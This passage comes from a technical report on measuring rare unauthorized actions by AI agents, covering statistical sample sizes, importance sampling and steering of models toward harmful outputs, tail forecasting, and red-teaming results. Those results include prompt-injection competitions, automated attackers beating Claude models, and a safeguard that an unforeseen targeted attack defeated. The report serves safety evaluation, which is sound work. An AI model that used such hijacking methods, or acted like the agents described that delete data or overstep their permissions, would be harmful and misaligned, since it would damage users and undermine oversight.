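The same arithmetic limits what a tester gains by asking a judge the same question repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that a model's repeated ratings of the same item on one benchmark correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### How clustering changed AuthorizationBench's harm comparison

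AuthorizationBench compared tasks with and without direct harm by running all 24 configurations on both versions of 91 scenario pairs, which produced 2,184 matched pairs of runs. A McNemar test ignores the matched runs that ended alike and checks whether the rest favour one version more than chance would. It gave p = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an imbalance about once in 500 studies. But the test treats the 24 results from each scenario pair as independent. If the wording of one pair happens to make violations more likely in the version without direct harm, it will affect many of the 24 configurations, and the test will count the same accident of wording many times.

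The researchers therefore averaged the difference over the 24 configurations and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 91 resulting differences by size and compares the positive with the negative ones. The result, p = 0.12, was too weak to establish a difference. Judging by the two p-values, the effective sample was about a quarter of the nominal one, but this comparison is rough because the tests differ.

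Some effects remain when results are analysed by scenario. Benign pressure led to more violations than malicious injection (p = 0.002 over 87 scenario pairs). One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did commit violations less often when harm was present (17.9% against 24.4%, p = 0.005). Repeated runs would be enough to support a claim about these 91 pairs only, but a claim about harmful and harmless tasks in general needs many pairs.

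### Detecting a change between versions

Developers often want to know whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one, which software engineers call regression testing. Bhardwaj gives a formula for the number of runs per version. With p₁ as the old violation rate and p₂ as the new one, it is

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here α is the accepted probability of a false alarm, β is the accepted probability of missing a real change, and the z terms are the corresponding points on the normal curve. For a significance level of 5% (one-sided) they are 1.645 and, for 80% power, 0.842. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the developer needs

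n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 1,820

runs of each version. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 18,500. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex agent run, the first test would cost between $18,000 and $55,000 for the two versions together.

Comparing two violation rates takes more trials than putting an upper bound on one. By Kaur's figures, 299 trials without a violation are enough to bound the rate at 1%, but showing that a fix has halved a 1% rate takes about 3,679 trials of each version.

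The formula assumes independent runs of both versions. Testing both on the same scenarios reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty then affect both versions equally and partly cancel. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), this works if the two models tend to do well and badly on the same questions. If the two versions' outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, about 960 shared scenarios would be enough to detect the rise from 1% to 2%. Clustering therefore makes a comparison on shared scenarios more precise, although it makes an estimate of a single rate less precise.

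Repeating a fixed benchmark averages out the randomness of sampling on its own tasks, but does not show how the agent would perform on other tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that, with 80% power, it takes about 9 complete passes through a benchmark per agent to detect a 2-point improvement in its score, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

AgentAssay gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that an agent's true success rate is at least 85%. If the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and becomes a pass at 200. To save runs, the framework can use a sequential test, which updates a score after each run and stops when the score crosses one of two limits set in advance. If a developer tests many scenarios separately, the framework tightens the threshold for each. Without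 that correction, 50 independent scenarios tested at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time.

Bhardwaj tried the framework on five models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and programming) in 7,605 trials. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, which is 78% fewer. But every agent passed every time, so this result shows how soon the test stops when nothing fails, not how often it would detect an agent that had become worse.

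A separate method, which compares features of a run such as its length and steps, detected changes in behaviour with 86% power, but a change in length is not necessarily for the worse. The paper also reports a 100% saving from analysing stored records of earlier runs, but acknowledges elsewhere that this cannot apply to a new version, which has no stored runs. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation.

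### Very low rates

Engineers of aircraft software faced the problem of very low failure rates decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy would take an expected 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

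Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to first reveal the faults that cause the most failures, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failure can provide evidence that it hasn't.

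Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they operate. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Ashmore (2014) also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that such measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

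Agents partly fit the exception, because testers can run thousands of copies in parallel. Three million five-minute runs would take about 25 hours on 10,000 copies. At $5 to $15 a run, they would cost $15 million to $45 million, which a large company could afford for an important system. But testers would also need three million independent scenarios that resemble real use, and a judge reliable enough to find a violation that occurs once in a million runs. These are harder to get, and parallel computing doesn't provide them.

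### Can prior evidence reduce the testing?

The binomial bound treats the agent as if nobody knew anything about it before the test. A Bayesian analysis starts with the tester's prior beliefs and updates them, so good prior evidence can replace some of the runs. In odds form,

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose the tester wants to decide whether the violation rate is an unacceptable 1% or an acceptable 0.5%. Each clean run multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by 0.99/0.995. Kaur calculates that it takes 915 clean runs to reduce those odds by a factor of 100. If earlier evidence has reduced them by a factor of 10, it takes only 458. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same earlier evidence reduces the number of clean runs needed from 9,204 to 4,602.

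Bayesian methods don't help a tester who lacks such evidence. If all violation rates seem equally likely beforehand, then after 3,000 clean runs, the next 3,001 have only an even chance of all being clean.

The prior evidence also has to apply to the system being tested. AgentAssay can use results from an earlier version to give the sequential test a head start. Bhardwaj's guarantee on false alarms then holds only if the two versions' pass rates differ by at most half the change the test is meant to detect. Otherwise, the error can grow by a factor of e raised to the size of the head start, so a head start of 2 could turn a 5% error rate into 37%. So the developer must already know that the new version is much like the old one, which is largely what the test was supposed to establish.

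For very low rates, the tester's conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose a tester believes that the violation rate is either one in a million or one in 10,000. An agent with the higher rate would still get through 3,000 runs without a violation 74% of the time. If the tester initially considered the two rates equally likely, a test with no violations would raise the probability of the lower rate to only 57%. To finish at 95%, the tester would have to start at 93%. That initial confidence needs separate support, such as a proof that the code around the model blocks the action. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining test results with other kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

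## How can violations too rare to observe be estimated?

An agent can have a violation rate of one in a million for two different reasons. Every scenario may carry the same tiny risk, so that a violation depends on an unlucky random draw. Or one scenario in a million may lead to a violation every time, and the others never. The two cases call for different estimates. For a single scenario, the tester wants the probability that a run contains a violation. For a whole deployment, the tester wants the probability that at least one of the n scenarios the agent meets produces one. If pᵢ is the probability for scenario i, the probability for the deployment is

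1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Researchers have mostly studied these quantities for chatbots, with a prompt in place of the scenario and a harmful answer in place of the violation.

Random sampling can produce harmful answers even from models that seem safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when they always took the most probable token, but when they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74.0% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer.

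### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The method has four steps:

1. Draw test prompts from the same source as the deployment's prompts, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
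2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ: ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the point where S equals 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The method assumes one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S is approximately linear at high scores.

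Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, ignoring the minus sign. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, although only one test prompt in 1,000 had a probability above 0.01%.

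To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions from the model's token probabilities, without sampling any answers.

The new method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4. The new method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so they were less likely to give false reassurance.

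In another experiment, closer to the behaviour of agents, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, for example about whether to accept changes that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts of how many sets would make the model favour the misaligned answer were off by about one order of magnitude, compared with about four for the simpler method. However, Pochampally's comparison showed that choosing an answer is not the same as acting.

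The forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking longer ones would have cost too much. They depend on ten data points, so a different sample of prompts can change them considerably. They also assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt their prompts to the model.

Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of any harmful answer, rather than the probability of a fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and found close agreement between the predicted and actual values. This was an easy test of extrapolation, since the second group was only about twice as large as the first and a random split puts rewordings of the same questions in both.

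### Importance sampling

For a single scenario, the tester can make violations more common by changing the model. Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model, called the proposal, that misbehaves more often than the original, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of output x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a violation and 0 if it isn't. From k samples x₁, …, xₖ drawn from the proposal, the estimate is

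(1/k) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the sample's weight. If the proposal produces a particular violation 500 times as often as the original model, each occurrence counts as 1/500 of a violation.

Suppose in one scenario the invoice assistant can leak personal data in two ways, by attaching the wrong file or by replying to everyone on an email thread. The true probability of a leak is 0.1%. The table compares ordinary sampling with a good and a poor proposal.

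| | Original model | Good proposal | Poor proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches the wrong file | 0.02% | 10% | 50% |
| Replies to everyone | 0.08% | 40% | 0.001% |
| Leaks nothing | 99.9% | 50% | 49.999% |
| Typical estimate from 100 runs | 0% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

If the original model were tested with 100 runs, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no leaks. With the good proposal, about 50 of the 100 runs would leak. Each leak has a weight of 1/500, so together they count as 0.1 violations per 100 runs, a rate of 0.1%.

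The poor proposal would also leak in about 50 runs, but almost always by attaching the wrong file. Each of those leaks has a weight of 1/2,500, so the estimate is 0.02%, a fifth of the true value. About one test in 1,000 would include a reply to everyone, and that single run, with a weight of 80, would raise the estimate to 80%. The estimates average out to the true 0.1% over many tests, so statisticians call the method unbiased, but nearly every individual test gives a figure far too low. The tester could not tell this from the sample, because all the observed weights are the same.

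#### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues made their proposals by activation steering. They recorded a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of it to the activations as the model generated text. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they could blend the token probabilities of the steered and original models or switch back to the original after a set number of tokens.

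The paper tests the method on five open models. Estimates from 1,000 steered answers per question generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers, and the paper reports that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. But 10,000 ordinary answers contain, on average, only one instance of an event with a probability of 10⁻⁴, so they can't verify estimates much below that, such as the paper's lowest, 5 × 10⁻¹².

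The same study shows how little an estimate for one prompt reveals about similar prompts. The researchers had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

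#### Training a proposal for rarer events

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the proposal instead of steering it. They adjust the model's parameters in 300 small steps. Each step rewards outputs that look closer to the target event and penalises departures from the original model. The penalty increases when the importance weights become too uneven.

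The researchers tested the method on events whose true probability they could establish separately, such as a particular word appearing in the next 50 tokens. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, they measured how many samples it took for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples and ordinary sampling about 92 million. Importance sampling still used about 950 times less computation when training the proposal was included.

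The reductions were much smaller for more complex events. When three given words had to appear in any order, estimating a probability of 3.7 in a million took 196 times fewer samples and 11 times less computation than ordinary sampling. At a probability of 8 in 100,000, training took more computation than it saved.

Yang and colleagues call the failure in the table's last column under-coverage. Training can cause it by concentrating the proposal on the first few routes it finds to the event. The penalty makes this less likely, but they acknowledge that the observed weights can't prove that the proposal covers every route. They recommend choosing a reward that is too broad over one that is too narrow. For example, if the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the tester can reward every delete command. This wastes some samples on deletions that fail for lack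 of permission, but a narrower reward might steer the proposal away from an important route.

### Copying promising partial runs

Other methods leave the model unchanged and devote more of the test to runs that seem likely to end in a violation. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once, each with an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, they group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in the target event, copy answers in the small groups, and discard some in the large ones.

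For example, suppose 10 of 100 unfinished answers look suspicious and together carry 10% of the probability. The method might replace them with 50 copies that carry 0.2% each, and reduce the other 90 to 50 that carry 1.8% each. Once the answers are finished, the tester adds up the shares of the harmful ones. The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

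In a test where the true probability was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best versions of the method produced estimates whose average over 40 repetitions was within 5% of that value. Individual estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation larger than the probability itself. The method was at best about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. When it grouped answers only by how toxic they already were, without using the model's internal activations, it was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

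The method used by Liu and colleagues is most useful when the definition of a violation changes. They widened their definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the old samples. For the widest definition, their best estimates stayed within about 2% of the true value, while the proposals of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low because they had been steered toward the narrower event. A company would face the same problem if it added a new category to its personal-data rule.

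A related method, subset simulation, splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The tester keeps the most suspicious 10% of samples, generates new samples within that group, and repeats. Five rounds reach a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often a chatbot will break its safety rules when a given share of its users are attackers. When that share was at least one in 1,000, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The company running the chatbot also has to supply the share of attackers, which it may not know.

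### A lower bound from known bad branches

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a limit that is certain to hold and doesn't rely on samples being representative. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. The method assumes that an answer that has become harmful stays harmful, so the tester can count the whole probability of a branch as soon as it becomes harmful.

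Suppose the invoice assistant has a 2% chance of starting to forward a customer's file and, once it starts, a 0.1% chance of choosing a forbidden address. That branch has a probability of 0.02 × 0.001, or 2 in 100,000. If a separate branch with a probability of 1 in 100,000 also leads to a leak, the total probability of a leak is at least 3 in 100,000. Finding more branches that lead to leaks raises this lower bound.

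The tree is far too large to search completely, so the algorithm first explores branches that are probable and close to a "harmful" direction in the model's activations. A poorly chosen direction makes the search less productive, but the lower bound it produces remains correct. In one experiment, the researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. After about 1,000 generated tokens, the lower bound was 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answer, which gave a binomial upper limit of 5.2%. The true probability could lie anywhere between these two figures.

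If a company tolerates at most one violation in 100 million runs, a lower bound of 4 in 10 million proves that the model is not acceptable. A low bound does not prove that the model is acceptable, because the search may have missed the worst branches. To prove that the risk is below one in a million, the tester would have to find harmless answers with a combined probability above 99.9999%, and these are normally spread over too many branches to search. The guarantee also covers only what the judge recognises as harmful.

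Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for their method, under certain assumptions, but it only limits how far the estimate can exceed the true probability. The estimate could still be too low, which is the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether to release an agent.

### Scoring the estimators

The choice of score can decide which estimator looks best. A common measure is the squared relative error, (estimate/truth − 1)². An estimator that always returns zero never detects a risk, yet it scores 1 on this measure, which is better than the 81 scored by an estimator that is ten times too high. Yang and colleagues instead count how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth, treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error, and report the error that 95% of estimates stay within.

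*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, came from about 4.3 billion runs. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned zero. Of the two methods that worked better, one tended to overestimate, while the other was less biased but its estimates varied more. The less biased method did better on most comparisons when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, and the overestimating method did better when the score penalized underestimates more.

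Overestimating a violation rate may delay a release or lead to unnecessary safeguards, but underestimating it may lead to the release of a dangerous agent. A tester should therefore decide how to weigh these errors before choosing a method.

### Can the methods estimate unauthorized actions?

No published study appears to have applied a rare-event estimator to an agent's tool calls. Yang and colleagues mention agents that delete databases as motivation, but their tests concern words in short texts. Agent benchmarks count violations directly, which works because their tasks make violations common. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs.

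Some features of authorization would make estimation easier. Once sent, an unauthorized email or payment is a violation whatever the agent does next, as the generation-tree method requires. For an exact rule such as the payment cap, a program can judge every run without error. In importance sampling, if the original model and the proposal work in identical test environments, the probability of each response from the environment is the same for both and cancels out of the weights.

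The length of a run is a bigger obstacle. A weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If every token is 5% more likely under the proposal, the weight changes by a factor of about 130 over 100 tokens and about 10²¹ over 1,000. An agent's run can easily be longer than that. Using the proposal only at a few decisive steps, such as the choice of a recipient, would help, but a violation may depend on something the agent decided much earlier. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations of several turns, but they tested only single answers from models that don't reason before replying.

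Most of these methods also need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The provider has that access but may not have the company's harness or scenarios. Steering a model towards harmful answers also may not produce the right violations. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a credential problem, and a proposal that makes a model more malicious could easily fail to produce violations of that kind. A proposal for authorization would need examples of agents overstepping their authority while trying to help, which benchmarks such as AuthorizationBench could provide.

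Copying partial runs needs less access. The tester has to save the state of a half-finished run, including its files, mailbox and account balances, and restart the run from that state several times. This is practical in a sandbox, but the tester would also need a good way to tell when a run is heading for a violation.

Forecasting from the most dangerous scenarios doesn't require access to the model's internals, but a tester without that access must run each scenario repeatedly to measure its elicitation probability. Running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million at Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 a run. A scenario with a violation probability well below 1% would usually show no violation in 100 runs. The method needs about ten scenarios with at least one violation, so it cannot produce a forecast for an agent that never oversteps in the test.

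Forecasting may still suit agents better than methods that estimate risk in a single scenario. Violations in the benchmarks cluster in certain scenarios, so much of the risk probably comes from which scenario the agent meets, and less from chance in how it behaves there. If the same holds for rare violations, even a perfect estimate for each tested scenario would miss most of the risk, because the test would not include the scenarios where those violations occur.

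## What does red teaming show, and how can its coverage be argued?

When most of the risk lies in scenarios that a random test is unlikely to include, a tester can search for them deliberately. In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker and look for inputs that make the agent misbehave. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a low rate, or a search that finds nothing, is much harder to interpret.

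### Why an attack success rate is not a violation rate

A violation rate is defined for a stated distribution of scenarios, but attackers choose their inputs instead of sampling them. They try an input, watch what the agent does, change the input and try again, so their success rate depends on their skill and patience as well as on the agent.

Suppose 0.1% of the invoice assistant's runs involve a malicious email, and 5% of those emails succeed. Attacks would then cause a violation in 0.005% of runs, or one every two days at 10,000 runs a day. But the 0.1% and the 5% are not stable, because an attacker who finds an email that works 80% of the time will stop sending the others and send that one more widely. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic points out that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that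 summarises it.

An attack success rate also leaves out violations that happen without an attacker. AuthorizationBench found that violations were more common under benign pressure than under its planted attacks. Red teams usually work in simulated environments that block nothing, so their counts include out-of-scope requests that a company's permissions or enforcement might have stopped.

### Tailored attacks and repeated attempts

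The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, made an early measurement of how much the attacker matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent meets planted instructions while doing an ordinary task.

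The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the same model, using a random subset of the tasks in one environment. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks from that environment. It also worked in the other three environments, so the attackers hadn't merely fitted it to the tasks they practised on.

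CAISI also looked at five malicious goals separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when the attacker had 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the probability of at least one success in 25 would be

1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁵ ≈ 0.9999999993

So some goals must have been easier to attack than others. For example, a 71% chance of success on four goals and no chance on the fifth would produce both averages, though the real differences were probably less extreme. Averages also don't reflect severity. The large theft of files had a low success rate, but one success would do far more damage than many harmless emails.

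### The 2026 competition

Dedicated attackers can find weaknesses that a small team misses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Each scenario gave them one place to plant text, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it.

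Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. The gap is much smaller when measured by scenario. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. A company that cares about one particular weakness, such as leaking customer files, would learn more from the scenario counts.

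An unauthorized payment is a violation whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards, so the published rates, which require the agent to hide the action, understate authorization violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met those criteria in about 24% of the cases where it took the action, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

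In other ways the competition favored attackers, who could see the conversation before their text and knew the exact action required. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn. That claim is too strong if it refers to what a skilled attacker could achieve, because the average includes beginners' failed experiments. Dziemian and colleagues themselves warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment.

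For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The attackers showed no sign of running out of successful attacks, although many successes reused an approach that had already worked. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks based on the pretence that the agent was inside a simulation. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

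When the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, the results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test suite made only from the Qwen attacks would have given Claude Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though participants in the same competition had beaten it in 13 scenarios. Many attacks also failed when replayed on the model they had originally beaten, so a single failed attempt doesn't show that an attack is harmless.

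### Newer models and stronger attackers

Later models do much better against attacks of this kind. Gray Swan turned the competition into a benchmark, using attacks that transfer well between models. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. According to Anthropic, attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

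The table compares several published results with those expected if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The tests used different scenarios and attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Expected if independent and uniform |
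|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% within 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | about 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 1.0% within 15 | 1.0% |

Where attackers had many attempts, the observed figure is well below the expected one, because in some scenarios every attempt failed. In the last two rows the figures nearly agree. At such low rates, 15 attempts are too few to show whether the successes come from a few weak scenarios or could happen in any of them. The result for Claude Fable 5.1 also rests on only five successes in 7,124 runs. Nobody can safely extend it to an attacker who makes thousands of attempts.

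These attacks were also fixed in advance. To test coding agents against an adaptive attacker, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated red teamer from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer models. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, for models that reason before acting and have no safeguards specific to prompt injection.

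| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |

The stronger attacker changed the models' safety ranking as well as their rates. Claude Opus 5 looked safer than Claude Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of the attacker and much less safe against the later one. So even a comparison between two models holds only for the attacker used to make it.

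The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 also reflect the whole product more than the model alone. A safety classifier diverts some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all of the stronger attacker's successes came from diverted requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But the diverted requests may have been more dangerous, so this doesn't show how Claude Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

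Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, since real attackers can't usually practise on the system they are about to attack. That is a fair objection to using 90.9% as a forecast, but the weaknesses are still a concern, because the attacks worked on the model and a real attacker might find one of them another way. Fixed tests are becoming less able to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is one reason OpenAI trained its own automated red teamer.

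### When a red team finds nothing

Anthropic also tested agents that use a web browser, in 110 simulated environments with ten attempts in each. With a set of safeguards called auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1. If each environment counts as one trial, the exact binomial upper bound on the share of such environments in which an attack would succeed is 2.7%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to environments and attacks like those in the test. The red teamers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the new model or its safeguards.

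Only 29 of the 1,100 attempts, spread across ten environments, succeeded without the safeguards, so this was a weak test of auto mode. If auto mode faced about 29 dangerous attempts and stopped them all, its miss rate for such attempts could still be as high as 10%. If attempts in the same environment tend to end alike, it is safer to count the ten environments instead of the 29 attempts, which raises the limit to 26%.

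*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of auto mode in the coding agent Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. A researcher's targeted attack later succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small sample. Seventy-two scenarios without a successful attack give an upper limit of 4.1% on the attack success rate. That limit never applied to an attack designed after the test, so the researcher's result doesn't contradict it.

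A clean result shows only that a particular group of attackers found nothing with the knowledge and time they had. A report should state who the attackers were, what they knew, how long they had, and whether they could adapt to what they saw. To conclude that few weaknesses remain, a tester also needs an argument about what the search covered.

### The coverage argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

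1. The tester has described the space of possible failures and divided it into parts.
2. The tests include every part.
3. The tests of each part were demanding enough that they would probably have exposed a failure there.

If all three premises hold and the tests found nothing, any remaining failures are probably few or hard to trigger. A tester can support some of these premises much better than others.

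The first is the hardest to establish. An attacker can write anything, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes coverage of the "enormous space of possible natural language attacks" as an unsolved problem. Failures without an attacker are no easier to list, and few testers would have anticipated the one at PocketOS.

Authorization makes this premise easier to justify in one respect. A tester can't list all the causes of a violation, but can often list the forbidden actions. The invoice assistant can break its payment cap only by making a payment, whatever persuaded it. A division by action can therefore be complete for an exact rule, even though each part contains unlimited routes to the action. For the personal-data rule, and for intended authority that nobody has written down, the list of forbidden actions is incomplete too.

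The second premise is mostly simple to check, because once the parts are defined, a program can count how many of them have a test. The danger is choosing parts so large that one test seems to cover more than it does.

The results from Shade show how easily the third premise can fail. Against Claude Opus 5, the earlier attacker made 200 attempts on each of 13 scenarios without a success. For any one of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on that attacker's success rate. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.9% of attempts over all 40 scenarios. Even if it had succeeded every time in the other 27, its average in those 13 would have to be

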